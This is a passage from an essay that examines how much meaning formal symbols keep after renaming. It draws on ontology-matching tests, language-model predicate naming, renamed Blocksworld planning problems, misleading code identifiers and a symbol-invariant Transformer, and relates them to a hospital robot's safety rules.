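The second encoding depends only on which names share a prefix. If the hospital replaced "patient/" with "x7/" and "drug/" with "q2/" throughout, the encoding would save the same number of bits, although nobody could guess what the names stood for. If every subject got its own random name, the encoding would save nothing, but the data set would still record which subjects were people. The formal facts therefore also contain the information that the study measured, and renaming does not remove it from them.

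Someone who reads the name "Tent" also learns that the object keeps off rain and that people sleep in it. The measurement compares names only with formal types and properties, so it misses this information if no fact in the data set mentions it. It also can't detect false names, so a publisher who consistently described dinosaurs as tents would get the same result as one who described real tents.

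The study also looked only at names in the subject position, which are mostly names of things, such as item1024. In the robot's rules, the names that matter are predicate names, and "Harms" and "Consents" carry a great deal of meaning that neither rule states. De Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the meaning in names. I expect the true amount to be far above any such bound for a specification with two rules.

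### Matching a renamed vocabulary with its original

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) compares programs that match the terms of one formal vocabulary with those of another. In its 2005 contest, many of the tests gave the program a vocabulary for bibliographies, with classes such as Book and Conference, and an altered copy of it, and the program had to pair each term in the copy with its original. OAEI's *Benchmark2 test library* (2011) keeps almost all the test numbers from the first contest, and its key lists what each copy lacks.

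The table gives recall, the percentage of the correct pairs that a program found. The edit-distance program, which OAEI included for comparison, looks only at how similarly two names are spelled.

| Removed from the copy | Edit distance | Falcon | Dublin | OLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| names | 3 | 98 | 96 | 62 |
| names and comments | 3 | 87 | 28 | 56 |
| names, comments and class hierarchy | 6 | 82 | 25 | 46 |
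| names, comments and properties | 3 | 70 | 9 | 24 |
| names, comments, hierarchy, properties and instances | 3 | 24 | 0 | 6 |

The comments explain the terms in English, so a copy without names still had part of its labelling. When the comments were removed too, Dublin's recall fell from 96% to 28%, which suggests that it had mostly been matching comments. Falcon still found 87% of the pairs, so most terms in this vocabulary must have had a recognisable place in the structure. When the structure was also removed, Falcon's recall fell to 24%. Another program, OMAP, found every pair in that test, but only 3% of the pairs it proposed were correct. A program would get such a score by pairing each of the roughly 33 classes in one version with every class in the other.

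Newer programs also had trouble with this kind of test. In 2014, OAEI reported that three systems had constant problems with the most heavily altered copies and sometimes returned no results.

Matching is much easier than naming because the program is given the original names. With both versions of the robot's two rules, a program could match all four predicates correctly, since each has a different formal role. If the hospital added the rule about deception, the program could only guess which symbol was Harms and which was Deceives. It would match either all five predicates correctly or only three, for an average of four.

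A perfect match doesn't show that two texts have the same subject, either. If we gave the program the renamed robot rules and the family version, it would pair the symbol for Harms with "parent of". In the contest, the organisers guaranteed that the copy came from the original.

### Asking language models for the names

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, gave language models logical rules with some predicate names missing. Such rules arise in practice because programs that learn rules from examples sometimes invent a predicate to make the rules shorter, and give it a placeholder name like "inv". For instance, given facts about mothers and fathers, a program can define "grandparent" by inventing a predicate that covers both, which a person would call "parent".

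The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Cohere's Command R+ and three small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model suggested names three times and then chose among its own suggestions. The last column counts the final choices of all models together.

| Case | Predicates to name | Some of the names left in place | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
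| co-authors | 1 | author, researcher, paper | 7 of 7 |
| grandparent | 1 | grandparent | 6 of 7 |
| cousins | 1 | the name for cousins | 4 of 7 |
| family | 5 | mother, father | 21 of 35 |
| arithmetic | 16 | integer, float, the sign > | 77 of 112 |
| least common multiple | 2 | least common multiple, greatest common divisor | 4 of 14 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini did best, each getting 25 of the 26 names right. Some of the weaker results had little to do with logic. One small model, FalconMamba, rewrote the arithmetic rules with different letters, and another, Falcon3, named only one of the five family predicates, perhaps because it was told to give "only ONE suggestion for each predicate". The models tested are at least a generation older than those of 2026, which would probably get more names right.

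The scoring was sometimes harsh. Only Command R+ got credit for naming the predicate that Gentili and colleagues called isDivisor. Three of the other models reversed the relation by answering with a version of "divisible", but o3-mini got no credit for "divides", which in mathematical English means the same as "is a divisor of".

Gentili and colleagues also tried a chemistry data set from real research, with 24 predicates to name. GPT-4o suggested "fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping" for anthracene, a molecule with three fused rings. This describes what the rule checks, much as McDermott's Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher described a program, but it isn't the name a chemist would use. The same model suggested "nitro_group_count" for a predicate that counts nitro groups, but the variables in the printed rule include Drug and Nitro. The model could presumably read these, since Gentili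 and colleagues describe replacing only predicate names.

They considered this experiment unsuccessful and blamed that partly on having removed nearly all the predicates' names, which they thought unlikely to happen in practice. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, since a learning program normally starts with named predicates, but a renamed safety specification ordinarily has nearly all its names removed.

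### The same definition with two names

One of their later cases shows how much the remaining names matter. They had a learning program work out which places one can reach on a map, and it invented this predicate:

inv1(x,y) if road(x,y)

inv1(x,y) if one_way(x,y)

Gemini called it "directly_connected", and two of the other models chose "is_connected". A summary by the company OwnYourAI prints the corresponding definition from the family case:

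h0(x,y) if mother(x,y)

h0(x,y) if father(x,y)

Five of the seven models called this predicate "parent". If we rename every predicate, both definitions become the same pair of rules, "G1(x,y) if G2(x,y)" and "G1(x,y) if G3(x,y)". The models could tell from the names "mother" and "road" that one case was about people and the other about roads. The other rules in the two cases also differ, but it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out the subjects from them.

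Given the meanings of "mother" and "father", the definition fixes exactly which pairs h0 covers, and the model only has to supply the English word for that relation. The same was true of most of the arithmetic predicates. Six of the seven models named both multiplication and division when given the rules for them.

Only two models named the same operations in the case of the least common multiple, where the predicates appeared without definitions:

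least_common_multiple(x,y,z) if G(x,y,v) and greatest_common_divisor(x,y,w) and H(v,w,z)

The expected answer was that G multiplies and H divides. For 4 and 6, the product is 24, the greatest common divisor is 2, and 24 divided by 2 is 12, the least common multiple. But G could also give the square of the product, 576, if H took the square root before dividing. Or G could give the least common multiple itself and H could return its first input unchanged. The rule allows all three readings, so the two successful models must have used something besides the rule, most likely the textbook formula.

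The grandparent rule, by which x is a grandparent of y if h0(x,z) and h0(z,y) for some z, leaves a similar choice. Suppose Eva is Karl's mother and Karl is Mia's father, while Olga is Tom's mother and Tom is Lea's father. If h0 instead links Eva to Tom, Tom to Mia, Olga to Karl and Karl to Lea, it no longer means "parent", but two steps still lead from Eva to Mia and from Olga to Lea, so the grandparents are the same. Six models still answered "parent", which appears in the rule as part of the word "grandparent".

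### Why arithmetic can come back and harm cannot

Arithmetic might be recognisable with every name removed, if we had enough of it. Multiplication distributes over addition, so 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4. Addition does not distribute over multiplication, because 2 + (3 × 4) is 14 and (2 + 3) × (2 + 4) is 30. A reader who had the results of both operations for many whole numbers could therefore tell which was addition and which was multiplication. Replacing the numbers with other objects, as in Newman's proof, would hardly matter, because any objects with the same structure can serve as the whole numbers.

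A large family register would also have an unusual shape, since everybody would have one G2 and one G3 and nobody could be their own ancestor. A reader might well guess that G2 and G3 are parents, but couldn't tell whether the register describes people or racehorses, because both have the same shape. Unless the register contains some further difference between the sexes, the reader also couldn't tell which of the two is "mother" and which is "father". Axioms as dense as Hayes wanted would exclude more readings, but they couldn't exclude anything else with the same structure.

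A reader can learn much less from the renamed robot rules. They contain no definition of G3, no table of cases and no familiar word, and they fit a street market and a hospital equally well. Copying the structure is also useless here, because a relation among planets can have the same structure as harm without anyone being hurt.

A language model might still answer "harms" and "consents" when given the two renamed rules. Such rules are common in writing about robots and medicine, so the model could be right even if the structure hadn't ruled out the alternatives. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence that the structure determined the name, because it would be about as likely if the model had picked the most familiar subject. Gentili and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen similar rules in training. They think this unlikely for the map case, which they designed themselves,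 but that case still contained the words "road" and "reachable".

*ADVENT*, a system described in 2026, has a language model invent predicates together with their names and definitions, so it has no names to recover. But the definitions can be much narrower than the names suggest, which was McDermott's original complaint.

Looking for a second reading, as Padoa's method does, is a better way to find out whether structure determines a name than asking a model for its first guess. A developer who wants to test a model could use pairs of specifications that become identical after renaming. Suppose half the test cases come from hospitals and half from street markets, and all have the form of the robot's two rules. Nobody can name the subject correctly more than half the time on average. A model that always answers "harms" will score half, because it will be right about every hospital case and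 wrong about the rest.

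## Experiments on readers and language models given renamed symbols

A reader may be able to follow renamed rules without knowing whether they come from a hospital or a street market. Researchers have tested this by giving readers the same formal task under different names and counting how often they get it right. If only the names change, the logic of the task stays the same, so any difference in the results must come from the readers or from how the researchers grade the answers.

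### Stacking blocks under other names

Many of these tests use Blocksworld, an old puzzle for planning programs. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The rules give each action's preconditions and effects, and a planning program uses only these. To pick up x, for example, x must be on the table and free, and the hand must be empty. The action makes all three conditions false and makes it true that the hand holds x. After renaming, this action becomes G5, which requires G1(x), G2(x) and G3, makes them false and makes G4(x) true.

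PlanBench, a 2023 set of planning tests for language models by Valmeekam and colleagues, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld in which "pick up" became "attack" and "on top of" became "craves". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary language models solved almost none of the renamed problems. But Mystery Blocksworld removes the helpful words and adds misleading ones at the same time.

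In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open language model from 2024. They replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names throughout with meaningless ones. A program then carried out each plan and counted it as correct only if every action was possible when its turn came and the last one reached the goal.

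| Names replaced | Problems solved, of 40 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| all | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

Qwen never refused to answer. It proposed more actions that were badly written or impossible at that point in the plan.

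The intervals in the first and last rows overlap slightly, but they assume separate samples, and all five rows use the same 40 problems. The strength of the evidence depends on how many problems went from solved to unsolved and how many went the other way. If Qwen lost 11 problems and gained none, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about once in 1,000 trials. If it lost 24 and gained 13, the largest turnover the totals allow, chance would do so about once in ten. Names probably do affect Qwen's results, but 40 problems are too few to establish by how much.

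In another test from the same paper, Qwen did slightly better with Mystery names, which is a reason for caution. It solved 35.0% of 40 problems with Mystery names and 30.0% of 40 with ordinary Blocksworld names. Debnath and colleagues generated the two sets separately, and they contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the names. The 30.0% is also far below the 67.5% in the first row of the table. A simple search program had solved every problem in the renaming experiment within a fixed limit, and the separate set may have included harder ones. On the same two sets, a smaller version of Qwen went from 40.0% with ordinary names to zero with Mystery names, and Google's Gemma 2 9B went from 40.0% to 27.5%.

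### The planner as a control

Debnath and colleagues also ran a symbolic planner, which solved all 100 problems they sampled from each version. It was bound to, because they sampled only problems that the search program had already solved, and renaming cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Their results for a classical estimate of difficulty, computed by ignoring everything that actions make false, are more informative. The estimate's rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.89 in Blocksworld and 0.92 in the Mystery version.

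The fall from 27 solved problems to 16 therefore measures how much Qwen depended on the words. It does not show that the renamed rules have less content, since the shortest plans were the same whatever share of the names was replaced. We had to list the interpretations that fit the robot's two rules to find out how little those rules exclude, and the result did not depend on whether a language model could follow them.

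Blocksworld's starting position, rules and goal all use the same symbols, so a plan is correct if it reaches the goal as the formulas define it, whether or not any blocks exist. A safety specification is different because the hospital wants Ana herself not to be hurt. A robot could follow the specification's formulas perfectly and still hurt her, because nothing in them connects G3 with her pain.

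### How a reasoning model adapts to new names

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 300 four-block puzzles. The table compares the original names with the first of their 15 sets of replacement names, which they call namings.

| Language model | Original names | First Mystery naming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

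QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It wrote about 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle with the original names and about 16,200 with the new ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and may solve both versions easily.

Kharlapenko and colleagues then examined what happened inside QwQ during those 16,200 tokens. A language model represents each occurrence of a token as a long list of numbers. The researchers collected the lists for "attack" and the other action names at different stages of the reasoning. They then subtracted the average for all four actions from each action's average to isolate what distinguished that action.

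As the reasoning went on, the numbers for the word that stood for "pick up" in one naming became more similar to those for the corresponding words in other namings. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time QwQ stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted the later numbers into an early stage of the reasoning, accuracy rose to as much as 43%. This suggests that the adaptation helps QwQ solve the puzzle and isn't just a by-product of long reasoning.

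The language model from which QwQ was developed adapted in nearly the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning. The ability to adapt may therefore be common among language models, while reasoning models have the advantage of writing enough text to use it.

As QwQ works through a puzzle, "attack" comes to have the same role for it as "pick up", because the two words have the same preconditions and effects. QwQ gets this role from the rules alone, and the role is what a planner needs. It would work equally well if the "blocks" were shipping containers or entries in a database.

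### Names that mislead

QwQ's accuracy varied from 5% to 47% across the namings, although the logic was always the same. It did worst when the new words suggested operations that reverse each other, such as "open" and "close", or formed a sensible story, such as a court case or a gardening cycle. It did better when the words were largely unrelated. Kharlapenko and colleagues think that related words make it harder to set their usual meanings aside.

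Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated missing names from misleading ones more directly by renaming the variables and functions in short programs without changing what the programs do. In one version they used placeholders such as "var0", and in another they took the names from an unrelated program. They then showed language models the code with two descriptions, one of what the code does and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names, so guessing would be right half the time.

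| Language model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four language models chose the right description almost as often when meaningless placeholders replaced the original names, so they could work out the answer from the code. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description in more than a fifth of cases. When asked to complete a program, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names (89.4% against 86.2%), but only 57.5% of its completions worked when the names were misleading.

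These language models were old when the study appeared, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect with different instructions and further training, but a gap remained.

Names mattered much less when the surrounding code made the answer plain. In a separate test, the language models had to state the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where nearby lines settled it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and not always for the worse. This suggests that bad names would do less damage to a specification whose rules settle most questions than to the robot's two rules, where readers have to get nearly everything about harm from the word itself.

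People rely on names too. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Finney and colleagues as finding that people understand formal specifications better when the names are meaningful. Shen and colleagues report that descriptive names can help programmers find faults faster, depending on the task and the programmer's experience. They also cite evidence that misleading cues in code can give programmers a false first impression of what it does.

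Familiar words can cause errors in logic even when nobody chose them to mislead. In a 1983 experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

The hospital could easily make this mistake. Someone who has read the robot's rules may agree that they forbid it to do anything to a patient without consent, because a rule about consent ought to do that. But this claim, Does(a) → Consents(a,p), doesn't follow from the rules, which require consent only for harm. A reviewer who sees the renamed version, G1(a) → G4(a,p), has no reason to find it believable and has to check it against the rules. So it may be worth proofreading a specification in its renamed form, even if everyone uses the original names for other work.

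### Memory as a rival explanation

A language model may do worse after renaming because it saw the original task, or its solution, in training. The original names would then have helped it recall an answer, regardless of what they meant. Many researchers use renaming to test for this and treat a lower score as a sign of memorisation.

Bisharat and colleagues examined that practice on 111 tasks in which a language model reads an English description of a system and writes a formal specification of it in TLA+. They replaced the names the original author had chosen with random ones of the same length. They then used the checking program TLC to confirm that each renamed reference specification, the human-written answer to the task, still passed its checks. After the renaming, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of writing correct specifications fell from 28.3% of attempts to 18.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 9.2%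 to 7.0%.

Most of the fall came from the grading. TLC looks up the properties it checks by name, and in 78 of the tasks the description omitted at least one of those names. For example, one task described a barrier at which several processes wait for one another, and TLC required a property called TypeOK. An experienced author might guess that name, but nobody could guess Octvcq, which replaced it after the renaming. Opus 4.8's score on these 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero.

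Bisharat and colleagues therefore graded the answers again by behaviour. Their program tried to match the variables in an answer with those in the reference specification, then tested whether the two allowed exactly the same behaviour. It rejected all 105 reference specifications that the team had deliberately damaged. The table shows the results for the 90 tasks on which this method worked.

| Language model | Grade | Original names | Random names | Fall in points (95% interval) |
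|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 (4.7 to 16.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |
| GPT-5 | by behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 (−3.6 to 3.3) |

Grading by name can also pass answers that should fail. TLC checks a property as the answer defines it, so an answer that defines TypeOK as "true" passes that check. A hospital would make the same mistake if it required every supplier's specification to include a property called NoHarm but didn't read the definition.

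To separate the effect of memory from that of unfamiliar names, Bisharat and colleagues split the tasks in half and trained one copy of a language model on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Renaming lowered the correctness of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by 4.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4) on new tasks, where memory of the task can't be the cause. For Gemma 4 31B, the drop on new tasks was 1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

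Renaming lowered correctness by about three and a half points more on familiar tasks than on new ones, but for both language models the interval for this difference includes zero. The effect of memory was clearer in the probability that a language model assigned to the reference specification. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the increase. A lower score after renaming can therefore combine the effects of memory, unfamiliar names and the way the test looks up names, which a single score doesn't separate.

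The falls under the behaviour grade may have been small because the language models could still read most of the labelling. Bisharat and colleagues' renamed descriptions kept 91% of the ordinary words from which the author had formed names, so the barrier task still mentioned a barrier and its processes. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen only the formal rules and the problem, so no English explanation remained after they replaced the names. That may be why the fall was so much larger in Blocksworld, although the tasks and the language models also differ.

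Memory could also explain part of the result for Blocksworld. Debnath and colleagues generated their own problems, so Qwen is unlikely to have memorised the 40 solutions. But its training data probably included many Blocksworld plans with the usual names, and renaming may have removed the benefit of that training as well as the help Qwen got from the meaning of "stack".

In other cases, memory can hide the difficulty that renaming adds. Kharlapenko and colleagues used random strings as names in one version of their puzzle. QwQ recognised it as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000 tokens. They concluded that some version of Mystery Blocksworld had probably been in its training data, which would explain how it recovered the original names. An experimenter who saw only the score might have credited QwQ with working out unfamiliar rules.

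A researcher could avoid much of this difficulty by writing new, unpublished rules for an imaginary machine, then giving half the language models a version with sensible names and the other half a version with arbitrary ones. No model would have been trained on either version, so a difference in scores would come from the meanings of the words or from strange words being harder to process.

### Equivalent theorems with unequal chances of proof

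In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested language models that write Lean proofs. They produced 5 to 15 versions of each of 488 mathematical problems, with a Lean proof that each version was equivalent to the original. Most of the changes were mathematical, such as writing x² + 4x + 4 as (x + 2)². They renamed the variables and assumptions in only about a fifth of the versions they first generated, so the results don't measure the effect of names alone.

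DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had eight attempts at each problem. On one half of the collection, it proved 78.4% of the original statements but an average of 71.1% when given randomly chosen equivalent versions. On the other half, the rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. Developers commonly use the first half to choose between versions of their provers, and Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger drop there to the prover having come to depend on surface features of the statements. Again, the drops could reflect familiarity with the original wording rather than a difference in difficulty.

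As a partial remedy, they divided 64 attempts among eight equivalent versions of a problem. The prover solved 80.8% of the first half and 68.8% of the second, compared with 79.5% and 66.8% when it used all 64 attempts on the original. Lean checks every proof, so one successful attempt is enough. The hospital couldn't use the method in the same way, because no program can confirm a language model's verdict that an injection harmed Ana. But it could ask for the verdict several times with "harms", "hurts" and "injures" as the predicate's name, and send the case to a person if the answers differed.

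### A network that gives renamed inputs renamed answers

Repeated attempts reduce a language model's sensitivity to names but don't eliminate it. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) built a variant of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in which the choice of names can't affect the result. An ordinary Transformer learns a separate list of numbers for every symbol in its vocabulary, so it may treat p and q differently just because they occurred in different places in its training data.

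The designers first state which symbols are interchangeable. The network then makes one copy of the input for each of these symbols, and in each copy it marks that symbol as "this" and all the others as "other". For the formula a ∧ ¬b, the two copies are:

- for a: this ∧ ¬other
- for b: other ∧ ¬this

Renaming a to q and b to r leaves the copies unchanged. They all pass through the same layers with the same settings. With three or more symbols, "other" covers several of them, so the network also has to combine the copies. It averages them, except at positions holding an interchangeable symbol, where it keeps the numbers from that symbol's copy. When the network writes its answer, it also takes the score for each interchangeable symbol from that symbol's copy.

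Renaming can therefore change only the order of the copies, and an average doesn't depend on order. Işık and Li prove that for any one-to-one renaming f of the interchangeable symbols and any input x,

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

where M(x) is the network's answer. The network makes a true for a ∧ ¬b if and only if it makes q true for q ∧ ¬r. This is the renaming theorem's guarantee in a weaker form, because the network can give a wrong answer as long as it gives the same wrong answer under every naming.

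They tested the network on three tasks. The simplest is to copy sequences containing symbols that were not in its training data. The second is to find truth values that make a formula true, and the third is to describe a sequence of events that satisfies a formula of temporal logic. For some training runs on the two logical tasks, they renamed the symbols in the training examples so that the symbols first appeared in the same order in every answer.

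| System | Training examples | Truth values correct | Sequences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Transformer | varied order | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| ordinary Transformer | fixed order | 41.6% | 34.1% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | fixed order | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | general training | 99.7% | 86.8% |

The ordinary network had learned the accidental order, and the new design prevented this. GPT-5.2, a general language model, was still slightly better at finding truth values.

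To measure consistency, Işık and Li rename a problem in many ways, translate the answers back into the original symbols and count how many different answers there are. If n renamed problems produce u different answers, the score is

1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)

so it is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. Their own network scored 1 throughout, as it must. On formulas with five symbols, which can be renamed among themselves in 120 ways, GPT-5.2 scored about 0.01 at finding truth values. That amounts to roughly 119 different answers to 120 versions of the same problem.

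The low score is compatible with GPT-5.2's 99.7% accuracy, because many formulas have several correct answers. GPT-5.2 might also give different answers to the same question asked twice without renaming.

The design has practical limits. Each interchangeable symbol needs its own copy of the input, and Işık and Li used at most ten such symbols in the logical tasks. The network also can't introduce a symbol that is absent from the input, so it couldn't write a proof that needs an extra variable.

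### Following the rules without knowing the subject

Suppose the hospital trained such a network to reason about its rules and declared Harms and Consents interchangeable. If the robot does an action that harms Ana, the network could learn to infer that she consents to it. It would draw the same conclusion from G1 to G4, and from the version about mothers and parents if those symbols were interchangeable too. These inferences wouldn't show that the network knew what harm is, because its designers prevented it from using the word.

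A language model that does equally well on the original and the renamed rules has shown that it can work out what follows from them without help from the names, which is useful if the names are missing or badly chosen. But its success is not evidence that anything outside the text fixes the meaning of G3. Conversely, a nurse who gets lost in the renamed rules may be an excellent judge of whether an injection hurt somebody, and the hospital could ground Harms in her verdicts.
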